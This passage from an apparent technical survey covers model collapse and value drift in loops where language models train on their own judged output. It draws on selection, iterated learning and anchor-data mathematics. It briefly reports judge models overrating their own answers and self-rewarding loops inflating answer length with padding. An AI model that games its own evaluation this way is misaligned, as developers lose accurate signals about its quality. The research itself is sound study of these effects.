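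When $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as fully optimising the model once with ordinary reinforcement learning and a penalty of strength $\beta=1/t$ for moving away from the starting model. Ten rounds therefore correspond to $\beta=0.1$ and a hundred to $\beta=0.01$. Adding rounds weakens the effective penalty, even if the settings within each round never change.

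Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 pictures and the researchers used a reward to select 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the model ended up producing almost only airplanes. They then used a reward not tied to any one class, the probability the classifier gave to its most likely class. The class proportions still became increasingly uneven, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Three independent runs gave similar results, which would be unlikely if drift were the cause.

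### Judges that disagree and judges that change

One fixed reward is a strong assumption. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds random variation to the rewards to represent people who have different tastes or are inconsistent. The loop still converges, now on the answers with the highest average of $e^{r}$, so disagreement among judges doesn't turn selection back into drift.

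When there are very many candidates, averaging $e^{r}$ instead of $r$ can favour divisive answers. An answer that scores +1 and −1 equally often averages about 1.54, while one that always scores 0 averages 1, so the divisive answer wins. This depends on each candidate getting its own random score. In Constitutional AI, both answers in a pair are judged by the same randomly drawn principle. If one principle favours the divisive answer and another disfavours it by the same amount, it wins 73 percent of comparisons under the first and 27 percent under the second, so the advantage disappears.

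Zhao and colleagues also prove that, without reference data in the mix, the end state is unstable, so a small change in the rewards can produce a completely different winner. If two values tie, for instance, a tiny bonus for one of them eventually makes it the only value left. The claim that the judge "decides" the outcome therefore needs care, because the deciding difference may be so slight that a new version of the same judge would reverse it.

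The judge can also change in response to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies users whose tastes move a little towards whatever the model currently produces. Without reference data, any possible output with a large enough head start becomes the only one the model produces, and users come to prefer it to everything else. In the main experiment, also on CIFAR-10, users who initially preferred airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats took over instead.

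The users' tastes moved by only 1 percent per round, so at least 82 percent of the original preference remained at the end. The experiment is therefore close to the fixed-judge case. Wei and colleagues found that faster adaptation changed the lock-in little. Their proof of lock-in covers a narrower situation, where one output already dominates and tastes nearly match it.

Their theory is about people, but a model that judges its own answers has a similar feedback loop. Under Ferbach and colleagues' rule with very many candidates, the log-probability reward from *Why Self-Rewarding Works* squares each answer's probability every round, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With two possible answers, a split of 60 to 40 becomes 69 to 31, then 84 to 16, then 96 to 4, and after four rounds the majority answer has over 99 percent. The minority answer would have a 40 percent chance of winning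 under drift, but it has practically no chance with this judge.

### Forecasting selection in a large language model

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the idea to a language model with about 501 billion parameters. The company trained the model first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then with reinforcement learning (RL). In a passage called "Predicting RL Evolution from the SFT Checkpoint", it explains how it borrowed from population genetics to forecast which behaviours RL would spread.

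The training method was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the training program calculates how many standard deviations each answer's reward is above or below the group's average. This number, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer.

For each behaviour, Reflection AI measured two quantities before RL began, using a few dozen scored groups:

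- $\pi$, the prevalence, is the share of answers that show the behaviour.
- $g$, the selective advantage, is how much more reward those answers earn than the rest, in within-group standard deviations.

A third number, $\kappa\eta$, measures how fast a model learns under the training recipe. The company fitted it to one completed run and reused it for the others.

Advantages average zero within a group, so answers with the behaviour have an average advantage of $(1-\pi)g$ and the others have $-\pi g$. Each type's log-weight (the logarithm of its relative weight in the model's output) changes by $\kappa\eta$ times its share times its average advantage. The behaviour gains $\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$ and the alternatives lose the same amount, which gives

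$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi),\qquad L=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

$L$ is the log-odds of the behaviour. The behaviour becomes more common if $g$ is positive and less common if $g$ is negative. If $g$ is close to zero, the behaviour stays as common as it was after SFT, apart from any drift.

In the standard replicator equation of evolutionary theory, each variant grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's average. With two variants, this is $dp/dt=s\,p(1-p)$, which is the same as $dL/dt=s$. The log-odds rise at a constant rate. Reflection AI's equation multiplies that rate by a further $\pi(1-\pi)$, so in terms of prevalence the factor is squared:

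$$\frac{d\pi}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,[\pi(1-\pi)]^2$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same squared factor for GRPO with good and bad answers. The factor arises because a rare behaviour appears in few of the sampled answers, so training has few chances to reinforce it. Under the standard equation, a variant takes about as long to rise from 1 to 10 percent as from 10 to 50. With the squared factor and a constant $g$, the first rise takes about seven times as long as the second. Rare habits therefore spread more slowly at first under GRPO than in a loop that keeps the better of two answers. The effect can be weaker in practice, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which is small when nearly all answers are alike. With an error-free checker, Rad and colleagues get a power of 3/2 instead of 2.

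Both equations simplify what happens inside a neural network. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses the standard replicator form in its analysis, but describes it as an idealisation chosen because it is easy to solve, not as the path that ordinary policy-gradient training follows.

The forecasts were still fairly good. Reflection AI used a companion equation, in which average reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards within a group, to predict gains on each part of the reward across 318 training runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for predictions based on the best reward the model could reach in several attempts. These figures are for reward. For individual behaviours, the company claims that the equation correctly predicted whether a given misbehaviour would spread or shrink under different reward functions. It used such forecasts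 to change rewards and filters so that training would suppress unnecessary formatting and template-like answers.

Rad and colleagues also studied judges that make mistakes. They subtract the rate at which the judge rewards bad answers from the rate at which it rewards good ones. If the difference is positive, good answers eventually win and the errors only slow them down, but if it is negative, bad answers win. A noisy judge therefore still selects between answers unless the difference is exactly zero, in which case the process is neutral, as in drift. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards, performance switched from improving to deteriorating when the difference was close to zero.

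The second result concerns values that the judge rates equally. Suppose 45 percent of answers are candid, 35 percent are tactful and 20 percent are rude, and the judge rejects rudeness but rates the other two equally. In Ferbach and colleagues' loop, candour and tact keep their ratio of 45 to 35. If drift then acted alone, candour would eventually replace tact about 56 percent of the time. Under GRPO's idealised dynamics, candour always replaces tact, because the more common of two equally rated answers gets more reinforcement. Tact therefore disappears even though the judge doesn't favour candour and chance plays no part.

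### Preferences that nobody wrote down

A constitution sets out what the judge should prefer, but the judge's choices can also reflect its own biases, such as favoring its own output. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six language models write answers, score them, and rewrite them up to ten times, keeping a rewrite only if the model's own score improved. All six overrated their work, and the overrating tended to grow. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4 scored its translations from Yoruba about 8 points higher than a human annotator did at the start and almost 15 points higher after ten rewrites, though the translations had not measurably improved.

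More recent work finds the same tendency in models that handle images as well as text. All the judges tested in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) favoured their own output, and models built on Alibaba's Qwen mostly favoured each other's. Some of this may be fair judgment. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model should prefer its own answers to a weak model's, and that early studies did not separate such justified preference from bias.

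Self-preference also matters less when one model writes both candidates, because a judge's preference for its own work then doesn't favour either one. It acts as selection if the judge favours the answer more typical of its own style, or if the candidates come from several models and one is related to the judge.

Answer length is a clearer case. Answers became more than twice as long in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with a separate, fixed judge. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three iterations, the last two on its own answers. By the third, the average answer length was about 5,600 on the benchmark's scale, up from 1,376 for the starting model and nearly three times GPT-4's figure. Many of the long answers were repetitive. When the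 researchers added a length penalty, the average stayed near 2,000, and the model did better in comparisons that correct for length. This one term cancelled most of the unwanted selection, once they knew what to penalise.

Vague principles allow a third kind of bias. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that words such as "harmful" have several reasonable meanings, and that a model asked to apply them settles on one without flagging the ambiguity. They cite an experiment in which a panel of judge models applied Anthropic's principles to the same scenarios. The judges disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85 percent of the scenarios.

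In a training loop, that choice of meaning can act as selection. A judge that counts hurt feelings as harmful will favour tact, while one that counts mainly bad decisions will favour candour. Both readings are consistent with the principle. But if one judge ranks every pair in every round, its reading is applied thousands of times in the same direction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues stress that making all judges agree would not solve this, because agreement can hide the fact that the principle allows more than one reading.

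### Whether selection is a problem at all

Developers could reply that this is the method working as intended, since they use preference training to change the model. That reply has considerable merit. If honesty is one of the constitution's principles and the judge rewards it, honesty should spread, and the loss of dishonest answers is a benefit. Selection is also easier to manage than drift, because its direction is predictable and developers can change it, as Reflection AI did with formatting.

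But the reply assumes that rewarding the right behavior spreads only that behavior. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) tested this with a small model and multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested a particular answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow them, and by the end of training it followed almost every wrong hint in the test questions. When the hints were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, they had almost no effect by the end of training. With four options, a hint that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than a guess, so following it earned no extra reward.

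The mathematics is a result from evolutionary biology called the Price equation. For a trait that depends only on the text of an answer, the change in its average level $T$ in one training step is

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,\,z)$$

where $z$ is the amount of the trait in an answer and $\omega$ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The trait spreads if answers that show it tend to become more likely, whatever the reason. It need not cause the reward, or be anything the developers thought about. Over 100 updates, the sum of these covariances matched the measured change in hint-following to within about 3 percentage points. The equation accounts for changes between two known versions of a model, though, and cannot forecast a whole run by itself.

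Soubki and colleagues mention Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes, which he bred only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

Selection also has no natural stopping point. A developer may want somewhat more tact without wanting every answer to be tactful, but a judge that always favours the more tactful answer will keep selecting for tact until candour is gone. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, longer answers may well have been better at first, but the same preference for length then produced padding.

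Before starting the loop, a developer can test whether the judge favors a known trait by giving it pairs of answers that differ in that trait and little else. With about 400 pairs, a 55 percent preference is two standard errors from an even split. Testing for a trait nobody has thought of is much harder. An example is the stock reassurance that spread in Bai and colleagues' over-trained assistant.

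## The view that the model's own biases win

A model's answers can change from round to round even with a huge sample and a judge that has no preferences, because the model's biases from earlier training and from the way it learns fill in whatever the latest data leave open. If a model learns tact slightly more easily than candour, each round will leave it slightly more tactful than the answers it trained on. The shift is in the same direction every round, as it would be with a biased judge.

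Psychologists found this effect in people long before language models existed. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes a 1932 experiment in which Frederic Bartlett asked someone to redraw a picture of an owl from memory. The next person saw only that drawing, and so on. After 20 drawings, the owl had become a cat. In a later experiment, the first person saw 20 points scattered around a line that sloped downwards, and nine rounds later the points sloped upwards. Random clouds of points ended up on the same rising line, so the starting picture made almost no difference.

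A training loop without a judge fits what researchers call iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of a previous learner who learned in the same way.

### Why the chain ends at the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if every learner follows Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior, $P(h)$, which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis $h$ before it sees any data. After seeing data $d$, it updates this to the posterior:

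$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Here $P(d\mid h)$ is the probability of the data if $h$ is true, and $P(d)$ is the average of $P(d\mid h)$ over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The learner samples one hypothesis from the posterior, then uses it to generate data for the next learner. For Griffiths and Kalish, the prior covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including data from elsewhere and the quirks of the learning method, so it doesn't have to be a conscious belief. For a language model, it would include the effects of pretraining.

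Suppose that at some point in the chain, the probability that a learner holds each hypothesis is exactly the prior. Its output then has probability $P(d)$, and the next learner adopts hypothesis $h'$ with probability

$$\sum_d P(d)\,\frac{P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}{P(d)}=P(h')\sum_d P(d\mid h')=P(h')$$

$P(d)$ cancels, and the probabilities of all possible data sets sum to 1, so a chain that has reached the prior stays there. The chain also reaches the prior from any starting point, as long as learners can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other, which a little noise in the data usually ensures. The first data set loses its influence because it enters the chain only once, while the prior acts on every learner. Statisticians use the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions.

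Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, but the same calculation applies to two policies for giving advice. Each model in the chain follows either a candid or a tactful policy, and the prior probability of candour is 60 percent. Each model sees one answer from its predecessor. In half of all situations the two policies recommend the same answer, so seeing it doesn't help the model tell which policy its predecessor followed. In the other half, 5 percent of answers go against the predecessor's policy by mistake. If the first model is tactful, the second, third and fourth models are candid with probabilities of 36, 50 and 56 percent. If the first is candid, the probabilities are 76, 66 and 63 percent. Both sequences converge to the prior of 60 percent.

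That figure describes many chains taken together. A single chain keeps switching between candour and tact, spending about 60 percent of its time on candour, whereas under drift it would eventually settle on one of them permanently.

### Learners that choose the likeliest hypothesis

A learner could instead always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. With the same numbers, the chain ends up candid about 95 percent of the time. When an example is uninformative, the posterior stays at 60 to 40 in favour of candour, so this learner always chooses candour. A learner taught by a tactful model becomes candid in 52.5 percent of cases, while one taught by a candid model becomes tactful in only 2.5 percent.

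The strength of the prior has almost no influence in this example. Any prior for candour between 50 and 95 percent gives the same result, so even a 51 percent lean becomes 95 percent. The exaggeration comes from the uninformative training examples. If every situation distinguished the two policies, the chain would spend half its time on each. A model's own bias should therefore matter most for traits that the training examples rarely involve, such as the tone an assistant takes with hostile users when all the human-written data concern ordinary requests.

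### Drift with a pull towards the prior

A real assistant is rarely all candour or all tact. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, studied learners who estimate how often to use each of two words for the same object. In their model, the prior works like a number of extra examples. Suppose a learner sees $N$ answers, $K$ of them tactful, and its prior counts as $A$ more answers, of which a share $m$ are tactful. Its estimate is

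$$\hat p=\frac{K+Am}{N+A}$$

Reali and Griffiths set $m$ at one half, but the formula works for any value. Since $K$ is $Np$ on average, the gap between the trait's frequency and the prior shrinks by a fraction $A/(N+A)$ each round.

Take 100 examples per round and a prior worth 10. The fraction is 10/110, or about 9 percent. If 90 percent of answers are tactful and the prior favours an even split, the expected share falls to 86 percent after one round and to about 70 after seven, which is roughly half the original gap. With more data the pull weakens:

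| Examples per round that bear on the trait | Share of the gap closed each round | Rounds to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9% | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 70 |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 347 |

All these figures assume a prior worth 10 examples, but the right number for a large language model is hard to guess. Some habits from pretraining may be worth hundreds of examples, while others may change after a handful. With a prior worth 500 examples, a round of 5,000 again closes 9 percent of the gap.

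Reali and Griffiths point out that geneticists already had this model, as the Wright–Fisher process with mutation. Their later paper, *Words as alleles* (2010), is about the link between Bayesian learning and drift. In the bag of marbles, each new marble usually copies the colour of the one drawn, but with probability $A/(N+A)$ it takes a fresh colour, which is red with probability $m$. This model matches Wright–Fisher exactly when learners use the estimate above. Learners who sample from their posterior add more noise and end up with the prior itself.

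With mutation, a lost variant can return, as it could in Gilestro's sequence-generating networks. With 100 examples, a prior equivalent to 10 examples and $m$ at one half, the variant's frequency fluctuates around 50 percent with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and never settles permanently at 0 or 100 percent.

With a prior worth less than about one example, the frequency instead spends most of its time near 0 or 100 percent and only occasionally crosses from one side to the other. Over a short run, this would be hard to tell from fixation by drift. Blythe (2015), in *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics*, notes that learning can push either towards or away from uniform usage, depending on the prior and on how many examples the learner hears. A push towards the majority variant eliminates the minority much faster than chance does.

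Reali and Griffiths tested for such a bias by having people learn competing names for objects and then pass on what they had learned. The learners showed no clear bias towards a single name after one generation, but the bias was obvious after a few. A developer who compares a model's answers with its training data after only one round could also miss a bias of this size.

The prior can also work against the judge. Suppose the judge picks the tactful answer in 55 percent of mixed pairs, while the model's prior is worth 10 examples, all of them candid. Leaving drift aside, candour's share settles where the two forces balance, at

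$$1-p=\frac{A}{N s}$$

where $s$ is 0.1, the strength of selection for tact. With 5,000 relevant examples per round, candour keeps 2 percent and the judge has almost complete control. With 200 it keeps half, and with 100 or fewer, tact disappears even though the judge prefers it. The size of the data set can thus decide whether the judge or the prior wins.

### Repeated training of two language models

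Yi Ren and colleagues extended the convergence result to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises the argument, whose main assumption is that in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, approximates Bayesian inference. If it does, each round of a model learning from model output amplifies the biases in its prior, always in the same direction. Ren and colleagues' experiments also used in-context learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, so separate evidence is needed for training loops that update the weights.

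Guo and colleagues ran ten rounds of training on two open 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, with five random seeds per condition. The first round's data came from 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each round, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers trained the original model on them. This is replacement with restarted training, so every learner has the same prior, as the theorem requires.

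The main measurement was compositionality, or how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. For instance, two sentences about one person giving something to another raise the score if both follow the same pattern. For LLaMA-2, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Human-written text scores about 0.43.

To test whether the early rise came only from the removal of messy, inconsistent text, the researchers started another chain from artificial passages with perfectly regular grammar. The score still rose a little, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. The two chains started from very different text but ended up nearly the same, much like the downward lines and random clouds in the drawing experiment.

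Comparing runs with different random seeds gives a better test against drift. The runs became more alike, with a standard measure of the distance between them falling from 0.042 to 0.019. If drift dominated, they should have moved apart, because each run accumulates its own sampling errors. Regular verb forms also spread in English, German and Turkish, although drift would not be expected to favour them in all three languages. In English their share rose from 62 to 87 percent, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third round.

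However, some of this pressure may come from how the researchers sampled the text. They used a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely words even likelier, and cut off the least probable words. Guo and colleagues treat a lower temperature as a narrower bottleneck, but it also pushes every run in the same direction. The final compositionality score was 0.37 at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.24 at 0.5, so temperature affects a chain's final score. But the score still rose and fell at 1.0, so temperature doesn't explain the whole pattern.

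Guo and colleagues also compared two filters, each of which kept 70 percent of the passages. A random filter made almost no difference, with a final score of 0.33. The other kept the passages that a larger model rated best for answering questions, internal consistency and summarising, and held the score at 0.48. Using a judge from a different model family gave 0.47. Since the random filter doesn't favour any passages, selection can't explain the decline in the unfiltered runs, but selecting for quality did prevent it. The quality filter was less effective on verbs, where regular forms still rose to 71 percent, so a judge can protect one trait from the model's biases while another continues to change.

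The simplest version of the theory does not easily explain the rise and fall. If a trait moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the prior each round, it should, on average, go straight there. Ren and colleagues' result likewise predicts steady amplification. Guo and colleagues explain the pattern with two pressures, one from learning and one from the need to communicate. Learning favours simple, regular patterns, which at first makes the language more systematic. Without the need to communicate, the language keeps getting simpler until it loses distinctions it needs. They suggest that Constitutional AI avoids this because its judge supplies the missing pressure, but Bai and colleagues ran only one pass, which is little evidence of what would happen over ten.

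All these measurements concern language. Guo and colleagues did not test whether honesty, caution or any other value moves towards a common endpoint, and a bias towards regular verbs is not evidence of a bias towards tact. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) argues more broadly that what people usually see as drift in model-generated content is a gradual shift towards what suits models, at the expense of what suits humans. The bias towards regular verbs fits that description, but the idea that values shift in the same way remains a hypothesis.

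### Neural networks and Bayes' rule

The main objection to this view is that training a neural network doesn't involve computing a posterior and sampling from it. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error, and the result depends on the step size, the number of passes through the data and other factors. Guo and colleagues accept that researchers have not established when this process approximates Bayesian sampling. They call their framework a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

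Griffiths and Kalish have a partial answer. They use Bayes' rule to describe what a learner concludes, without assuming that the learner performs the calculation. They add that one can interpret gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, as a search for the most probable hypothesis. If that interpretation is right, the less comforting result applies, and a slight bias turns into a near-certainty.

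Direct evidence also comes from networks that nobody designed to be Bayesian. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes work by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik on quantifiers, words such as "all" and "at least three". Most simple quantifiers are monotone. For example, if "at least three" is true of some number of things, it is true of any larger number. "Exactly three" is not monotone. The researchers had already found that networks learn monotone quantifiers more easily. They then ran 300 generations of ten small networks, with each generation learning from the one before, and monotone quantifiers emerged from random starting points. So repeated learning can amplify a network's bias without Bayes' rule. But these were simple networks with a tiny vocabulary, and the result doesn't provide a formula for where a large model would end up.

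A second difficulty is that the theorem assumes every learner starts with the same prior, but in continued training each model starts from its predecessor's weights. Chazelle and Wang remark that the drawing experiment fails if one person plays all the parts, because that person remembers the earlier pictures. Likewise, if a Bayesian learner keeps its previous conclusions as its new prior and then trains on its own output, the expected change in its beliefs is zero. They still drift, but more and more slowly, and nothing pulls them back to the original prior. Continued training could still amplify some biases, because real networks partly forget what they learned before and may favour simple patterns in every round, but the convergence theorem doesn't show that it will.

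Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, found that the outcome reflects the prior less directly when learners have several teachers. A loop that mixes answers from several models might therefore not settle on the model's own biases.

### Training sessions that grow

Griffiths and Kalish found that more data per round doesn't change where a chain of sampling learners ends up. Chazelle and Wang illustrate the consequence with English speakers who teach one another Quenya, a language invented by Tolkien, and after enough rounds end up teaching each other English.

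They then prove that Quenya can survive if the lessons get slightly longer each time. With a finite set of $n$ hypotheses, the taught hypothesis $h_1$ keeps at least a $1-\varepsilon$ chance of being the one each learner adopts if round $t$ has this many examples:

$$m_t=\frac{4}{d^2}\ln\frac{n\,t}{\varepsilon\,P(h_1)}$$

The distance $d$ measures how much the predictions of $h_1$ differ from those of its closest rival, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. In the earlier example, tact had a prior probability of 40 percent and half the situations were uninformative. Keeping tact with 95 percent probability in that example takes about 38 examples in the first round, 57 in the tenth, 76 in the hundredth and 95 in the thousandth.

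By the same mathematics, the loss can be very slow even when sessions don't grow. If every round used 38 examples, Chazelle and Wang's bound puts the chance that a tactful model's successor turns candid below one in 400,000 per round. The models would still be certain to converge to the prior eventually, but too slowly to matter in practice. With one example per round, convergence took about four rounds. For clear-cut policies, a few dozen informative examples per round may therefore be enough to prevent convergence for as long as any developer would run a loop.

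Traits that vary by degree are harder to preserve. For hypotheses on a continuous scale, Chazelle and Wang's result requires sessions that grow slightly faster than linearly with the number of rounds. The formula for frequencies gives a similar requirement. The pull in each round is about $A/N$, and these pulls have a finite sum only if $N$ grows faster than the round number. Roughly the same growth is needed to stop drift from eventually fixing a variant. Chazelle and Wang found that much slower, roughly logarithmic growth is enough if learners pick their teachers at random. A training loop could imitate this by having a randomly chosen earlier model write each round's answers.

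## The view that an anchored loop stays near its start

Most of the loops described so far discard old data, but developers can keep the original examples in the training set or mix a fixed share of them into every round. On this view, these ordinary precautions are enough to keep the loop close to where it began, because sampling errors stop adding up and a biased judge can push a trait only so far. The mathematics supports this for drift, often with very little anchor data. For selection, the outcome depends on the amount of anchor data and how strongly the judge favors the trait.

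### Keeping every round's data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested accumulation on small language models. They started with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that runs to about 470 million tokens. They trained a model on it and had the model write a new collection of the same size. Then they trained a fresh model, either on the new collection alone or on everything so far, and repeated the process. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so even the "real" data came from a model.)

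The researchers measured each model's loss on original stories held back from training. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts each next token on average, so lower is better. For a 9-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the first model's loss was 1.82. With replacement, it rose to 2.39 by the fourth model and 2.91 by the tenth. With accumulation, the fourth model's loss was 1.74, slightly better than the first. Llama 2 models with 12 to 126 million parameters showed the same pattern.

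The slight improvement probably comes from longer training, since the accumulated data set is larger. To test whether size explained the whole difference, the researchers ran another replacement loop in which the latest model wrote as much text as the accumulating loop had in total. Its fourth model had a loss of 2.18, so the extra text helped but did not make up for the missing old data.

The results for images were weaker. For another type of generator, trained on photographs of faces, the error rose even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. The model could still reconstruct a photograph of someone wearing glasses, so it hadn't lost the ability to depict them. A language model could similarly stop expressing a minority value without a visible change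 in its average loss.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a bound for linear regression, in which each model estimates $d$ coefficients from $T$ new noisy examples per round. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error of the $n$th model is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2},\qquad E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n$$

The sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645, so an accumulating loop's error never exceeds 1.645 times that of the first model, however long the loop runs. Replacing the data each round instead makes the tenth model's error ten times that of the first. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend the bound to a wide family of statistical models, if each round has plenty of data. The bound holds even though the original data make up only a tenth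 of the training set by the tenth generation and a shrinking share after that.

The same argument works for the frequency of a trait. Suppose the training set consists of $t$ equal batches of $n$ answers, and a share $p$ of them show the trait. The model copies that frequency and writes another batch, whose sampling error has variance $p(1-p)/n$, as in the Wright–Fisher model. But the new batch makes up only $1/(t+1)$ of the enlarged training set, so it moves the overall frequency by only that fraction of its error. The variance added in this step is

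$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n(t+1)^2}$$

The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on is $\pi^2/6-1$, or about 0.645, so the total variance with accumulation stays below $0.645\,p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the frequency in the first batch. This is less than the variance from a single round of replacement. If replacement continues, variance grows towards $p(1-p)$, its value once every loop has ended at 0 or 1. For an evenly split trait and batches of 50 answers, the standard deviation stays below 6 percentage points with accumulation but reaches about 21 points after ten rounds of replacement.

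Replacing the data with ever larger synthetic sets, as in the control experiment, does not quite give this protection, because the errors add up like 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., a sum that grows very slowly but without limit.

The old data used for training also have to include data from the start of the loop. In simulations with only ten samples per generation, Seddik and colleagues found that training on the output of the last few models delayed collapse but did not prevent it. When they drew the ten samples at random from the original data and all earlier models' output, only one of 100 runs collapsed in 500 generations. A developer can thus get much of the benefit of old data by sampling from the loop's whole history, without enlarging the training set.

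None of these loops had a judge, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave filtering by people to future work. Suppose a judge applies selection of strength $s$ to each new batch but not to the old ones. The new batch then shifts the overall frequency by about $s\,p(1-p)/(t+1)$. These shifts are all in the same direction and add up like 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit, so a favoured trait still takes over eventually, but slowly. Ten rounds of weak selection with accumulation have about the same effect as two with replacement, and a hundred have about the same effect as four.

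Reused random seeds could cause a similar problem, since stability analyses assume fresh sampling noise in each round, as *Break Step* points out.

### Anchor data as migration

A developer can also reserve a fixed share of each round's data for anchor data. Geneticists have long studied the equivalent process, in which migrants from a continent keep arriving on an island. *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* traces these island models to Wright, who co-developed the Wright–Fisher model.

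Suppose a round trains on $N$ independent answers, each of which comes from the anchor source with probability $m$ and otherwise from the current model. Let $p_s$ be the trait's frequency in the source, and let $V_t$ be the average squared gap between the loop's frequency and $p_s$ after $t$ rounds. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, work out how this gap changes for a simple model of text. For a trait with two forms, their result becomes

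$$V_t=\frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{N}+\left(1-\frac1N\right)(1-m)^2\,V_{t-1}$$

The first term comes from new sampling error. The second is what remains of the old gap, which shrinks because only a fraction $1-m$ of the answers come from the current model. The two effects balance when $V_t$ equals $V_{t-1}$. Dividing that value by $p_s(1-p_s)$ gives the expected share of variation that the loop loses in the long run:

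$$\frac{1}{N-(N-1)(1-m)^2}\approx\frac{1}{1+2Nm}$$

With 20 answers per round and a 10 percent anchor, the approximation gives a long-run loss of variation of 20 percent, and the exact formula gives 22 percent. A loop that starts at the source frequency loses about 20 percent of its variation in the first ten rounds and very little after that. Without the anchor, it would lose 40 percent in ten rounds and eventually all of it.

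The product $Nm$ is the average number of anchor examples per round that bear on the trait. When $m$ is small, this number determines the long-run loss almost by itself:

| Relevant anchor examples per round | Variation lost in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 1% |

Ten relevant anchor examples hold the loss to about 5 percent whether the round has 200 relevant answers or 20,000. These illustrative calculations assume that a model copies its training data faithfully, but they suggest that preventing drift takes little anchor data. A variant that vanishes by chance can also return from the anchor source, so its loss need not be permanent. The mathematics is much the same as for a model's prior bias, except that the developer chooses what the loop moves towards.

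The formula assumes new anchor examples in every round. Bakshi and Chakraborty stress that reusing the original sample is very different, because it adds no information about the source. The loop can converge on the source's true frequencies if fresh examples make up a fixed share of each round and the rounds grow steadily, but if it reuses one file, it can at best stay near that file's frequencies. This seems a fairly mild drawback for preserving values, because the error happens only once. If a trait should appear in 2 percent of answers but appears in 3 percent of the file, the loop will centre on 3 percent.

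Bakshi and Chakraborty also trained small GPT-2-style models on film plots. The models collapsed when trained only on synthetic plots after the first round, even though the number of plots grew each round. Accumulating data across rounds kept them from getting much worse, and they improved in one condition with new human-written plots in every round.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise cites work showing that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. A handful of relevant examples can be enough when drift is the only problem, but the required share is much higher when the judge is biased.

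### Anchor data against a judge

A judge pushes in the same direction every round, so the number of anchor examples is no longer what counts. Their share of the round has to be large enough to cancel the judge's push. Leaving drift aside, a round of selection followed by mixing gives

$$p'=(1-m)\big[p+s\,p(1-p)\big]+m\,p_s$$

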